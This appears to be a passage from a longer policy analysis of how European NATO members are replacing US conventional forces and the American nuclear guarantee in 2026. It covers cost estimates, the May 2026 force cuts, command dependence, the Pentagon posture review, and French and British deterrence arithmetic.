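Unlike Ukraine, NATO's European members have a defence treaty with the United States, but in May 2026 Washington told them that it would make fewer forces available to defend them in a crisis. By early July, NATO's top commander reported that European allies had "largely filled the gaps". A year earlier, researchers had estimated that replacing American forces in Europe would take many years and hundreds of billions of dollars. The allies were quick because they had to replace only a limited set of American forces, and they offered forces they already had. They did not have to take over the American role in commanding a European war, which may be the hardest part to replace.

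### Two estimates of what Europe would need

In May 2025 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, published *Defending Europe Without the United States*. The study assumed that a ceasefire would end the war in Ukraine by mid-2025 and that the United States would then begin to leave NATO and take its troops and equipment home. On these assumptions, Russia could pose a serious military challenge to NATO members, particularly the Baltic states, as early as 2027. IISS estimated that replacing the main American conventional forces would cost about $1 trillion, on top of what European governments already planned to spend.

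Equipment purchases account for $226 billion to $344 billion of that, depending on quality (Coi, 2025, *Replacing US military support in Europe would cost $1T*). The rest pays for maintenance, personnel and support over 25 years. *Europe faces $1 trillion military bill to replace US might on continent* (Harding, 2025) lists prices for the main items, including 400 combat aircraft for up to $64 billion, 20 destroyers for $50 billion, 27 air-defence batteries for $35 billion and 10 nuclear submarines for $22 billion. At the lowest prices, ships and aircraft make up $175 billion of the $226 billion. IISS found that European industry had begun to expand production for armies but had invested little in extra capacity for ships and most aircraft.

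Burilkov and Wolff's estimate for Bruegel and the Kiel Institute, published three months earlier, deals mainly with land warfare. It starts from NATO's planning assumption that 100,000 American troops in Europe would receive up to 200,000 reinforcements after a Russian attack. Europe would therefore need the fighting capacity of 300,000 American soldiers, or about 50 new brigades. The brigades would need at least 1,400 tanks, 2,000 infantry fighting vehicles and 700 artillery pieces to prevent a rapid Russian breakthrough in the Baltics, which is more than the French, German, Italian and British armies have combined. Burilkov and Wolff proposed raising defence spending by about €250 billion a year, from 2% of GDP to 3.5%.

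| | IISS | Bruegel and the Kiel Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Land, air and sea forces | Land forces |
| American troops to replace | 128,000 | 300,000, most of them reinforcements |
| Tanks | 600 | 1,400 |
| Infantry fighting vehicles | 2,400 | 2,000 |
| Cost | About $1 trillion over 25 years | About €250 billion a year |
| Left out of the cost or the analysis | Command, space, intelligence and surveillance, nuclear weapons | Nuclear deterrence, sabotage and other "hybrid" attacks |

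The IISS estimate comes to $40 billion a year over 25 years, roughly a seventh of Burilkov and Wolff's figure. The two differ mainly because IISS priced a list of equipment and the cost of running it, while Burilkov and Wolff proposed a level of spending for whole armed forces. Tank prices don't explain the gap, since both studies allow around 30 million, in dollars or euros, for each tank. At the price Germany has been paying, Burilkov and Wolff's 1,400 tanks would be a one-time cost of €40 billion, so most of their €250 billion a year must go on other things, such as recruits, ammunition, transport and fixing weaknesses in the armies Europe already has. They describe the figure as an initial assessment and admit that the calculation is not straightforward.

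The IISS calculated its figure more soundly, but it assumed that governments would carry out their existing plans. The European Union's security research institute (EUISS, 2025) found that much of Europe's new equipment had only replaced what governments had given to Ukraine, and that Germany's orders over two and a half years had done no more than that.

European NATO members and Canada spent $574 billion on defence in 2025, 20% more than the year before in real terms, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Window of Opportunity or a Window of Vulnerability?*. The increase, about $95 billion, is a third of what Burilkov and Wolff wanted. But a destroyer can take most of a decade to arrive after a government signs the contract.

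### The cuts of May 2026

NATO's plans for a war in Europe draw on the NATO Force Model, a pool of units that each member has said it could supply. In May 2026 the United States reduced its share of this pool. It did not publish the details, but a military source gave Reuters figures, reported in *Europeans to fill almost all gaps left by US in NATO defense* (Siebold, 2026).

| American forces available to NATO in a crisis | Before | After |
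|---|---|---|
| F-15 and F-15E fighters | about 150 | 99 |
| Refuelling aircraft | 79 | 63 |
| Maritime patrol aircraft | 26 | 15 |
| Large surveillance and attack drones | 24 | 12 |
| Destroyers | 17 | 9 |
| Aircraft carriers | 2 | 1 |
| Strategic bombers | 2 | 1 |
| Submarines carrying cruise missiles | 1 | 0 |

The cuts were deepest at sea, where NATO lost nearly half the American destroyers and two-fifths of the submarine-hunting aircraft. The United States kept four-fifths of its refuelling aircraft in the pool, and these are among the enablers Europeans would find hardest to do without. General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands both NATO's forces and American forces in Europe, said the reductions would gradually end an "unhealthy co-dependence". They would also free American forces for wars that might break out in other regions at the same time.

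On 2 July Grynkewich told Reuters that European allies had largely filled the gaps "in a matter of weeks". NATO was still looking for a substitute for the second bomber.

### New forces or old ones?

The allies must have offered NATO ships and aircraft they already owned, because new orders would take years rather than weeks to fill. At the prices in the IISS study, eight destroyers, eleven maritime patrol aircraft and fifty fighters would cost about $31 billion. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, had said in mid-June that the allies would fill "a lot" of the gaps, but gave no details.

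This could still be a useful change. If a government had been keeping a frigate for national tasks, NATO's staff can now give it a wartime role and include it in exercises. But Europe had the same number of frigates in July as in May, so the ship's national tasks, which may include protecting the country's own ports or serving overseas, no longer come first. Armies also have competing commitments. Burilkov and Wolff mention estimates that a peace settlement in Ukraine would need about 150,000 European troops to deter another Russian attack, and a brigade on guard there could not also reinforce Estonia.

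NATO probably has less to fight with than it had in the spring. Before the cuts, its commander could plan on the full American contribution, and European governments might have sent their uncommitted ships anyway once a war began. Now he has the same European ships but a smaller American contribution. The July announcement usefully covers a shortage in the plan, but it adds to NATO's strength only those ships that would otherwise have stayed at home.

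The American cut was also a change on paper. The eight destroyers still exist, and a president could send them to the North Atlantic in a crisis, just as an earlier president could have held them back despite the old plan. The allies therefore replaced one set of promises with another, and the transition gap between the two lasted weeks and cost very little. How long it will take to replace the ships themselves depends on orders that governments have only begun to place.

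No European ally has strategic bombers. Grynkewich said that where allies had no similar capability, NATO was looking for other ones "with matching effect". A fighter carrying cruise missiles can reach some of the same targets, but nobody can establish in peacetime whether it would deter Russian commanders as well as a bomber does.

### Command and integration

The cuts left Grynkewich, an American general, in command of NATO's forces, with American intelligence and a large American staff supporting him. The allies' performance in June 2026 is therefore no evidence that they could run a war without the United States. IISS had examined a NATO without the United States in an earlier study, published in 2019 and described in the World Economic Forum's *How much would it cost to defend Europe without U.S. help?*. IISS estimated that filling the gaps would cost $288 billion to $357 billion over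 as long as 20 years, and judged NATO's command structure indispensable.

*A European Way of War Without the United States* (Stewart, 2026) explains why European NATO forces depend on the United States even though, on paper, they match or exceed Russia's in several categories of equipment. A tank brigade is far more useful if its commander knows where the enemy is going. Satellites, high-flying drones and listening stations first have to find the enemy. Analysts then combine their reports into one picture, staff officers choose targets from it, and someone passes the orders to an aircraft or artillery battery that may belong to another country. The United States supplies a disproportionate share of what each stage needs. It also largely writes the technical standards that let Spanish radios communicate with Polish ones.

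Without this help, Europeans would have the same tanks but a slower and patchier view of the battlefield. Commanders who can't tell where an attack will come have to spread their troops along the whole front and hold more in reserve. They could still hit fixed targets deep in enemy territory, such as bridges and airfields, but would find it much harder to hit a column of reinforcements, which may have moved on by the time the order arrives. More Russian units would therefore reach the front intact.

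Europeans had some experience of this in Libya in 2011, when NATO took over an air campaign that governments presented as European-led. European air forces flew most of the strike missions, but they relied on the United States to suppress air defences, refuel aircraft, gather intelligence and help choose targets, and several ran short of guided bombs. They have improved since then, but Russia would be a far more demanding enemy than Libya, which was weak and could not threaten their bases.

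Much of the American contribution is experienced people. Americans are a minority of the staff in NATO's operational headquarters, but they hold many of the senior posts and are concentrated in intelligence, targeting, cyber and space. In February 2026 NATO announced that European officers would take over more of its leading commands. If Stewart is right, this will help only to a limited extent, because an American officer in such a post brings access to American satellites and agencies, and a European successor may not. He also expects Britain, France, Germany and Poland to compete for the top posts if the United States leaves, with no member strong enough to decide who gets them. Commanders would then spend more time negotiating with national governments, and decisions would take longer.

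Stewart gives an example from Kosovo in 1999, when Wesley Clark, the American general who then held Grynkewich's post, ordered British troops to block Russian forces at Pristina airport. The British commander there, Mike Jackson, refused, reportedly saying that he would not start a third world war. Stewart takes this as a warning of how much worse things could get without American leadership. It also suggests that NATO was never completely united under American command, so a European replacement has less to live up to than its critics sometimes imply.

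Masala (2026), in *How can a ‘Europeanized NATO’ defend Europe with reduced American support?*, separates equipment from command more sharply. He thinks Europe is broadly on track to replace the conventional equipment the United States is likely to withdraw by the end of the decade. This forecast depends on governments keeping up defense spending while they cut welfare, and on pro-Russian parties staying out of office. According to most military intelligence services, Russia could have a fully equipped army of 1.5 million by 2029. Even if Europe's weapons arrive in time, Masala expects it to be short of soldiers and to lack anyone who can make its armies fight together.

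Masala, a German political scientist, believes that only Britain or France could take over the American role in command, because both have nuclear weapons and officers who know American methods well. He leaves open whether other countries would accept British or French leadership, and whether either country has enough trained officers. He thinks there has been little discussion of the subject.

Stewart writes that European NATO has enough troops and equipment to contest a Russian offensive, and that the critical loss would be integration. Masala lists troop shortages as a major weakness in their own right, and doubts that better pay and conditions will attract enough recruits in countries that don't want to bring back conscription. Both positions can be reasonable, because the number of troops Europe needs depends on how well it can command them. Europe already has 1.47 million people on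 active duty, but in 29 national armies, while American troops would come in large formations under one command. Burilkov and Wolff argue that Europe must either coordinate its forces much better or recruit considerably more than 300,000 extra soldiers to make up for not doing so.

Higher budgets alone will not supply that command. It is closer to a best-shot good, which depends on the largest single contribution, than to a sum of 29 national efforts. Stewart expects European forces to be considerably stronger in two or three years, with more modern fighters, long-range missiles, ammunition and satellites. Integration, command experience and political cohesion will improve more slowly.

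Some of the new equipment will also depend on American support. The F-35 fighter needs American spare parts, software and mission data, as do the Patriot air-defence system and the P-8 maritime patrol aircraft, to varying degrees. A European navy that replaced an American P-8 with its own P-8 could have trouble keeping it flying a year after a real break with Washington.

### Fighting differently

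EUISS (2026) argues that deterring Russia "with less America" is hard but possible. In its view, Europeans would not necessarily have to replace every American capability, but they would have to take charge of all of conventional deterrence, including doctrine and command.

NATO's present approach relies on striking quickly and deep behind Russian lines. Stewart and Masala describe similar alternatives for a war that starts before Europe is ready. Europeans on their own would try to hold ground, deny Russia an early success and wear down its army until Europe's larger economy gave them the advantage. Masala sums up the aim as "not losing". He would rely heavily on drones near the front, partly to save soldiers, and on ordinary scouts and patrols where satellite pictures were missing.

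This approach needs less of the intelligence and coordination that the United States provides, but more soldiers, vehicles and ammunition, and Europe is short of those too. It is also much more attractive to countries far from the front than to those near it. EUISS considers a limited Russian campaign in Estonia and around the Suwałki Gap, the short border between Poland and Lithuania, more likely than an all-out attack. Estonia is small, so a defence that gives way slowly could still leave much of it occupied. Its government might reasonably prefer the old plan, which included American forces.

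Stewart calls his case deliberately severe because he assumes that no American help arrives. He thinks late, partial or conditional help is more realistic. That could create a different difficulty, because a European general who expects American satellites to be available next week may well wait for them instead of planning to do without them.

### The argument over American troops

The Trump administration's main argument for withdrawal is that Europeans should take primary responsibility for Europe's conventional defence so that American forces can move to the Indo-Pacific and the western hemisphere. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, has argued for years that the United States should concentrate on China. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, also argues that it is unfair for Americans to care more about Europe's defence, or pay more for it, than Europeans do. Grynkewich told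 the Senate in 2026 that greater burden sharing would let allies take on that responsibility for conventional defence while American forces continued to use Europe as a base for operations elsewhere.

Events since May give Colby some support. According to Fakti's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027*, he told EU defence ministers in November that Europeans had acted "almost immediately" to fill the gaps the United States left, and he thanked France in particular. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory would predict such a response, though normally only a partial one.

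Opponents of large cuts accept that Europe should do more. Real Clear Defense's *Don't Decimate U.S. Military Posture in Europe* (2026), published just before NATO's July summit in Ankara, welcomes the rise in European spending. But the timing of cuts matters, because EUISS expects Russia's military build-up to respond to how ready Europe is and how credible American commitments are. If American support weakens quickly while Europe improves slowly, Moscow has a reason to prepare for an attack sooner, with whatever forces it can get ready. Colby can answer that Europe improves slowly because American troops make delay comfortable. The two sides differ mainly on this point, and the events of 2026 do not settle it, because the allies were responding to a small cut and used forces that already existed.

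Opponents can also point to American interests. In 2025 refuelling aircraft based in Europe helped American bombers strike Iran's nuclear sites. When the United States went to war with Iran again in February 2026, it relied heavily on European bases and airspace, although several governments restricted their use. Wes Streeting, Britain's defence secretary, said in October that American forces were in Europe because it benefited the United States.

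This argument offers Europeans only limited reassurance. A base for flying to the Middle East needs runways, fuel and tanker aircraft, but not tank brigades or air-defence batteries on the Polish border. A president could therefore keep everything that serves American operations elsewhere and still remove much of what deters Russia.

### The posture review

The Pentagon made the first troop cut at the start of May, before the review began, when it ordered 5,000 troops to leave Germany within six to twelve months, according to PBS's *U.S. to withdraw 5,000 troops from Germany*. President Trump had just quarrelled with the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, over the war with Iran. The Pentagon also cancelled plans to send a battalion with long-range missiles to Germany. Later that month it announced that one of the army's four brigade combat teams in Europe, a unit of at least 4,000 troops,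 would go home, according to Hill (2026) in *US withdraw more than 4,000 troops from Europe*. That returned American troop numbers to their 2021 level, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours fewer commitments abroad, called the alarmed reaction to the announcement overwrought. EUISS largely agreed with her about the scale of the withdrawal, which it did not see as a problem in itself because the main American bases and headquarters remained. But it was concerned about losing the American missiles, because Europe has few long-range weapons of its own and had been counting on the American ones while it developed more.

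In June Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe, which was under way by late July, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon has ‘kicked off’ review of US force posture in Europe* (2026). UA.News' *The Pentagon has postponed the announcement of its plans* reports that by the end of August the Pentagon was preparing at least four options, from keeping current numbers to reducing them significantly. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hegseth had wanted to announce a further cut but the White House blocked it. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) cites a September NBC report of options to withdraw that many of the about 80,000 troops there.

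By mid-November allies expected an overall reduction of only about 5,000 American troops, mostly from Germany, and countries on the eastern flank might gain some (The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026)). Hegseth was due to give Trump his recommendations on 1 December. On 25 November the deputy American ambassador to NATO, Scott Oudkirk, told allies that the review's results would not be ready for their foreign ministers' meeting the following week, according to Gândul's *SUA amână prezentarea raportului privind reorganizarea prezenței militare americane din Europa*. Diplomats in Brussels expected the announcement in 2027 (The Straits Times' *US to delay review of military presence in Europe*).

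It is unclear whether these 5,000 troops are in addition to the 5,000 from May. The United States had about 86,000 troops in European NATO countries in March, so the first withdrawal would leave about 81,000 and a second would leave around 76,000, the minimum that Congress set in 2025. The Pentagon may go below that minimum only after consulting allies and analysing the risks, and the review includes both steps. Großwald adds that the restriction covers only money for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026. The minimum may therefore be weaker than it looks, although the Democrats' victory in November's congressional elections gives them other ways to obstruct a large withdrawal.

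### Did European effort reduce the withdrawal?

Bloomberg's sources, in a report carried by *The Straits Times*, gave two reasons for the smaller cut. Washington had looked favourably on higher European defence spending, and the Pentagon had realised how much it needed its European bases for the war with Iran. Countries bordering Russia had also offered to pay some of the costs of American troops. In November, Colby praised Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries for their "enormous progress".

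If spending did help, allies have less reason to fear that building a replacement early will encourage the guarantor to leave. The Pentagon said in May that the final number of troops would depend partly on how much of the continent's defence Europeans could take on. Taken literally, this means a stronger Europe would keep fewer American troops. Yet by November officials were apparently treating European effort as a reason to withdraw less. The administration may want to reward allies who pay, or it may be using their spending to justify a decision it made for other reasons.

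The order of events fits the second possibility rather well. European spending had already jumped in 2025, but the United States still cut its troops and its contribution to NATO's plans in May 2026. Between May and November, the more obvious changes were on the American side, as the war with Iran dragged on and the president's party did badly in the elections. By late November, Washington was also trying to revive peace talks over Ukraine, and a large withdrawal would have weakened the Western position. Three Russian missiles also exploded on Polish territory in November.

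If spending more on defence protected a country from the cuts, the biggest spenders should lose the fewest American troops. Poland is consistent with this, since it has spent heavily and may gain troops. But Germany, which Colby also praised, stands to lose the most. It has the largest American garrison, is further from Russia than Poland is, and quarrelled publicly with Trump in the spring. Geography and politics could explain the whole pattern even if spending made no difference.

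The reversal may also be smaller than it seems. The 25,000 figure was one of several options, and military staffs routinely draw up options that nobody expects to choose. Allied officials have reason to tell their voters that higher defence spending kept the Americans in Europe, and American officials have reason to say that pressure worked. Both would therefore credit European spending even if the role of bases in the Middle East war mattered more. European effort probably made a small cut easier for the administration to defend, but there is no good evidence that it prevented a large one.

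## France and Britain as replacements for the American nuclear guarantee

European governments covered most of the American cuts to NATO's plans with ships and aircraft they already owned. They cannot replace the American nuclear guarantee that way, because it is a promise that an American president would use nuclear weapons to defend an ally, even at the risk of a nuclear attack on American cities. France and Britain, the only European NATO members with nuclear weapons, agreed in July 2025 to coordinate their nuclear forces, and in March 2026 France invited other countries to take part in its nuclear exercises. But France has ruled out a formal guarantee, Britain gets its missiles from the United States, and Norway's foreign minister has described the French plan as an addition to American protection.

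### How likely a response has to be

A nuclear promise is especially hard to make credible, because no leader has ever had to keep one. The United States has supported its promise for decades by keeping troops and nuclear bombs in Europe and rehearsing their use, and a successor would have to build its own record.

An attacker can be deterred by a response it thinks is unlikely, if it would lose enough from that response. Suppose it gains G if nobody responds, loses C if somebody does, and thinks the probability of a response is p. Its expected gain from attacking is (1 − p)G − pC, which is zero or less when p is at least G/(G + C). If the attacker would lose nine times what it hopes to gain, it is deterred when it thinks a response is at least 10% likely. If it would lose only three times what it hopes to gain, the threshold rises to 25%.

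A smaller arsenal can therefore deter better than a larger one if its use seems more likely. Suppose Russia expects to gain G from an attack if nobody responds, and to lose 9G if America does. If it thinks the chance of an American response is 8%, attacking has an expected gain of 0.2G. If it expects to lose only 3G from a French response but thinks the chance of one is 30%, attacking has an expected loss of 0.2G. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure what Russian leaders believe.

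### What the calculation leaves out

The probability of a response, p, is linked to the harm it would do to Russia, C, although the formula treats them as separate. Russia would probably answer a nuclear strike with one of its own, so a French president would have most reason to fear ordering the response that would hurt Russia most. Adding warheads therefore raises C but may not raise p.

Nuclear threats may also fail to deter limited attacks. Suppose Russia wants only one Estonian border town, worth a tenth of G. If it would still lose 9G in a nuclear response, believing that such a response had about a 1.1% chance would be enough to deter it. But Russia may think the chance of anyone starting a nuclear war over one town is even lower than that. NATO would then have to deter the attack mainly with troops.

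An attacker may also be able to destroy some of the defender's weapons before the defender can use them, which lowers C. Aircraft at a few known bases are vulnerable, while submarines at sea are much harder to find.

The formula also assumes that the attacker loses nothing by holding back. If its leaders expect to lose L by not attacking, perhaps because they fear for their regime, the required belief rises to (G + L)/(G + C). With C = 9G and L = G, it doubles from 10% to 20%.

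### The four arsenals

These estimates for January 2026 come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

| | Warheads in stockpile | Of which deployed | Main delivery systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 land-based missiles, 13 missile submarines, about 60 bombers, many shorter-range systems |
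| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 land-based missiles, 14 missile submarines, 65 bombers, fighters carrying smaller bombs |
| France | 290 | 280 | 4 missile submarines, about 50 Rafale fighters |
| Britain | 225 | 120 | 4 missile submarines |

France and Britain together have about 12% as many warheads as Russia. By the reasoning that Olson and Zeckhauser attributed to France in building its nuclear force, the two countries don't need to match Russia's arsenal. In his speech at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, Macron (2026) claimed that one French submarine carries nearly a thousand times the power of the first atomic bombs. This is slightly exaggerated, since on Kristensen and Korda's figures a submarine carries about 80 warheads of 150 kilotons each, or roughly 800 times the power of the Hiroshima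 bomb.

The shortage is in smaller weapons. The United States keeps about 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, with yields adjustable from 0.3 to 50 kilotons. If Russia used one small nuclear weapon on a battlefield, an American president could reply on a similar scale. France has no battlefield nuclear weapons, and Macron rejected a graduated nuclear response. French doctrine allows only one warning strike before an attack meant to do irreparable damage. This is meant to keep France out of a limited nuclear war, but a president might hesitate longer over carrying out this doctrine than over using a small bomb.

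### British dependence and French independence

A British prime minister can order a launch without American permission, but Britain could not maintain its nuclear force for long without American help. It has bought the right to 58 Trident missiles from a pool it shares with the US Navy. Its warhead is a modified version of an American one, and it is developing the replacement in parallel with a new American warhead. Britain has also announced plans to buy twelve American F-35A fighters for NATO's nuclear mission. They would carry American bombs, so they would add nothing to a European deterrent if the United States left.

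After a break with Washington, the missiles already on Britain's submarines would still work. As they came to need servicing, however, Britain would have to develop its own missile or buy one from France, and redesign its submarines to fit it. The British force is under strain even with American support. Britain has not had a successful Trident test launch in more than a decade, and delays in maintaining its old submarines have lengthened patrols from 60 or 70 days in the 1970s to between 150 and 200 in recent years.

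France builds its own submarines, missiles and warheads, and is slowly expanding its force. It plans to base two more squadrons of nuclear-capable Rafales at Luxeuil in eastern France by 2035, which would probably double the number of these aircraft. The first of its next-generation submarines should enter service in 2036. France is less self-sufficient in supporting systems, especially the satellites that detect missile launches, so Macron wants European partners to help provide them.

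### What France and Britain have offered

In the UK government's *Northwood Declaration* (2025), signed on 10 July, France and Britain said their nuclear forces were independent but "can be coordinated". They also agreed that any extreme threat to Europe would prompt a response by both countries, but that statement doesn't define an extreme threat or commit them to a nuclear response. According to IISS's *The Northwood Declaration* (2025), Britain had never publicly considered such coordination with any country except the United States, and France had never said it could coordinate its nuclear forces with anyone.

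A joint steering group, led by the French presidency and Britain's Cabinet Office, first met in Paris that December. British officials also watched Poker, a French exercise that simulates a nuclear air strike.

Macron's March 2026 offer to other countries, which he called "forward deterrence", went further. Partners could join French nuclear exercises and contribute conventional forces to them. France could also temporarily send parts of its strategic air force to allied territory. This would benefit France too, because aircraft spread across the continent in an "archipelago" would be harder to destroy in a first strike. Macron also ordered more warheads and said France would stop publishing how many it has.

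The Atlantic Council's *What Macron's changes to French nuclear policy mean for European security* explains France's warhead increase partly by a belief that the existing arsenal was too small to project deterrence beyond France's borders. Macron himself, however, justified it by citing better enemy defences, proliferation, new regional powers and the possibility that adversaries might act together, reasons that would apply even if France protected only itself. Doubts about a French promise to protect its neighbours are mostly about whether France would be willing to act, and extra warheads can't remove them.

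Press reports described nuclear-armed aircraft going to allied countries, while Macron spoke more vaguely of "elements" of strategic forces. *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), from the Polish research institute OSW, reports that Paris did not envisage stationing its nuclear weapons in those countries, so a visiting Rafale may arrive without a nuclear warhead.

The idea behind the offer is old. According to Ifri (2026), a French research institute, France has formally recognised since 1972 that events outside its territory could affect its vital interests. After the Cold War it tried to discuss this with European partners, often with little success. The main change in 2026 was that the partners became more interested.

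### How other governments responded

Germany was the first to act. Before Macron's speech, its chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had speculated publicly about German aircraft carrying French bombs, according to Mediafax's *Macron anunță că Franța își mărește arsenalul nuclear*. *Île-Longue revisited* (Chevreuil 2026) notes that the speech explicitly ruled out nuclear sharing, which Merz's idea would have required. The two governments took more modest steps, setting up a steering group and agreeing that German conventional forces would take part in French nuclear exercises, starting in 2026, and that the two countries would make joint visits to strategic sites. By late July, a nuclear-capable Rafale had stayed temporarily at Nörvenich air base near Cologne (Höller 2026, *Backed by France, Macron sees Germany as nuclear-deterrence ‘vanguard’ in Europe*).

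Poland also joined the cooperation, which its prime minister, Donald Tusk, said would ensure that "our enemies will never dare to attack us". But when Macron visited Gdańsk, Tusk told him that Rafale jets with atomic bombs over Poland were not his dream, according to Liberal.gr's *Politico*, a Greek report of the visit.

The Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Sweden and Denmark agreed to talks in March, and Finland and Norway joined later. The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report from October, quotes Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, as saying his country wanted to be informed and involved. He had no plans for nuclear weapons on Finnish soil in peacetime and expected the process to take 10 to 15 years. Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said the plan supplemented the American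 guarantee and did not replace anything.

### Who decides and who pays

The French president alone would decide whether to use French weapons. Macron said that France would not share the planning or the definition of its vital interests either, and that there would be "no guarantee in the strict sense". He argued that a rigid guarantee would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty.

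Allies do not control American weapons either. Belgian, Dutch, German and Italian pilots train to drop American bombs, but the US Air Force keeps custody of the bombs and only the American president can release them. One European minister told the *Journal* that the French would let his country participate in their deterrent "as much as the Americans". But NATO members discuss American nuclear policy and plans together in the Nuclear Planning Group, which France has never joined. France talks to each partner separately, and the partners' officials then compare what the French told them.

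France pays for its own nuclear weapons, and neither France nor Britain has asked allies to help pay for warheads. Before Macron announced the increase, France planned to spend about 13% of its €413 billion military budget for 2024–2030 on nuclear forces, or nearly €8 billion a year. Britain has budgeted £31 billion for its four new submarines, with another £10 billion in reserve.

Macron asked partners to help build three conventional capabilities that Europe would need in a crisis before anyone considered nuclear weapons: early warning of missile launches, air and missile defence, and long-range strike. He called this a fair division of effort. The bargain is reasonable for the partners, who would still have useful radars and missiles if a later French president refused to protect them. But the largest burden of extended deterrence is the risk to the protector's own cities, which partners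 cannot share by contributing money.

### The American guarantee remains

The United States has not withdrawn its nuclear guarantee, so there is no gap yet, and the French and British arrangements have not had to work alone. According to a November 2026 Bloomberg report relayed by Albeu, an Albanian news site, the Trump administration wants Europeans to take on most conventional defence while the United States keeps the dominant nuclear role.

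The roles in this division of labour overlap, because American soldiers in Europe also make the nuclear promise more believable by serving as a tripwire, as they did in South Korea. If most of them went home, Russia might lower its estimate of p even if the official promise stayed the same. European troops would also still have to stop a limited attack, which the nuclear guarantee may not deter.

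*Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the Swiss Center for Security Studies, describes the French plan as valuable but dependent on NATO's existing nuclear arrangements continuing. If so, the plan could supplement the American guarantee but would be weakest if that guarantee ended, when Europe would most need a replacement.

### Deterring Russia and reassuring allies

Denis Healey, the defence secretary who refused the Gulf rulers' money in 1968, wrote in his memoirs that it took only 5% credibility of American retaliation to deter the Russians, but 95% to reassure the Europeans. The figures were a witticism, but the deterrence condition shows why 5% could be enough. A perceived 5% chance of retaliation deters an attacker who expects the damage from it to be at least 19 times what the attack could gain, and a nuclear response could easily do Russia more damage than that.

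To Estonia's government, the same 5% means a 95% chance that nobody would respond if deterrence failed. It can't know how much Russia wants Estonian territory or what Russian leaders believe France would do, so it can't tell whether 5% is enough to deter them. Reassuring allies therefore takes more than deterring Russia does, including evidence that allies can observe in peacetime.

Joint exercises and visits to submarine bases are good ways to reassure allies. They probably do more to reassure Finland and Germany than to deter Russia, which already knew that France had nuclear weapons. Macron's deliberate vagueness about where France's vital interests end does more to deter than to reassure, because an attacker has to allow for a French response almost anywhere and allies have to allow for the possibility that none will come.

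France's presidential election in spring 2027 adds another doubt, because Marine Le Pen's far-right party leads in the polls. The *Journal* reported that France kept sole control of the force to make the plan acceptable across French politics, including to Le Pen's party. Sole control may help the plan survive the election, but it also means that a new president alone could make it meaningless.

### Do two decision centres help?

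NATO has long argued that separate British and French decisions strengthen deterrence, because an attacker has to worry about London and Paris as well as Washington. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose Russia would lose 3G if any of the three responded, so that deterring it requires it to believe a response is at least 25% likely. If Russia thinks Britain and France are each 15% likely to respond, neither alone is enough to deter it. But if their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − 0.85², or about 28%, which is enough.

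The two decisions would not be fully independent, because the governments would consult, face the same Russian threats and watch each other's hesitation. If each did whatever the other did, the probability that at least one would act would stay at 15% and deterrence would fail. Closer coordination could still raise each country's own probability, since a French president who knows that Britain will act too has less reason to fear standing alone. Whether the Northwood Declaration helps depends on whether this increase outweighs the loss of independence.

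NATO argued that France and Britain add two centres of decision-making to the American one. Without the United States, only two of the three would remain. If Russia put the chance of each country responding at 15%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one response would fall from about 39% to 28%. The drop would be larger if Russia thought the United States more likely to respond than France or Britain.

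Having more centres of nuclear decision-making can also lead to mixed messages. In *The Archipelago and the Umbrella*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Stokes (2026) warns that without careful coordination, French forward deterrence could fragment NATO's signals and cause friction over bases. For example, France might fly Rafales to calm a crisis while the United States flew bombers to show resolve, and Russia would have to guess which flight represented NATO's policy.

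### Would Paris risk itself for Tallinn?

Charles de Gaulle built the French bomb partly because he doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York for Paris. Estonians can doubt France for the same reason. Macron's advisers argue that geography makes a French guarantee more credible than an American one. One told a conference in Warsaw that France, unlike the United States, shares a continent with its neighbours and is tied to them economically and socially.

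This argument is strong for Germany, because a Russian army on the Rhine would threaten France directly and Russia could hardly expect a French president to stay calm. It is much weaker for an Estonian border town, whose loss would not endanger France's survival. Macron asked in his speech whether the survival of France's "closest partners" could be at stake without affecting France's vital interests, but he did not list those partners. No Baltic state was among the participants named in March or October.

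Dabila (2026), in *El nacimiento de la disuasión nuclear europea*, accepts that nuclear weapons cannot protect every square metre of allied territory. His example is West Berlin, which NATO could not have defended with nuclear weapons without destroying it. The allies stationed soldiers there instead, so that a Soviet attack would start a much larger war. He sees the Baltic states and the Suwałki Gap as today's equivalents.

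The protection of Tallinn depends heavily on who has troops there. Britain leads NATO's battlegroup in Estonia, and France contributes soldiers to it. These troops act as a tripwire, making some British or French response far more likely, though not necessarily a nuclear one. The doubt that France would risk Paris to defend an ally is therefore well founded for a small, quick land grab, but considerably less so for an attempt to conquer Poland.

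### New national arsenals

A country that doubts all its protectors could build its own bomb, as Park Chung-hee tried to do in South Korea. Macron said in March that some countries in Europe and Asia were increasingly tempted to look for alternatives to guarantees they had relied on. Chatham House's *Macron’s nuclear weapons offer to Europe* (2026) describes preventing proliferation as one aim of his plan.

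The case for a national arsenal follows from the same formula. Russia would more readily believe that a Polish leader would retaliate for the destruction of Poland than that a French leader would, so a Polish arsenal could be smaller and still deter. It would also solve Healey's problem, because a government needs no foreign reassurance about its own decisions. The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that nuclear weapons make their owners cautious, and that their gradual spread might make war less likely.

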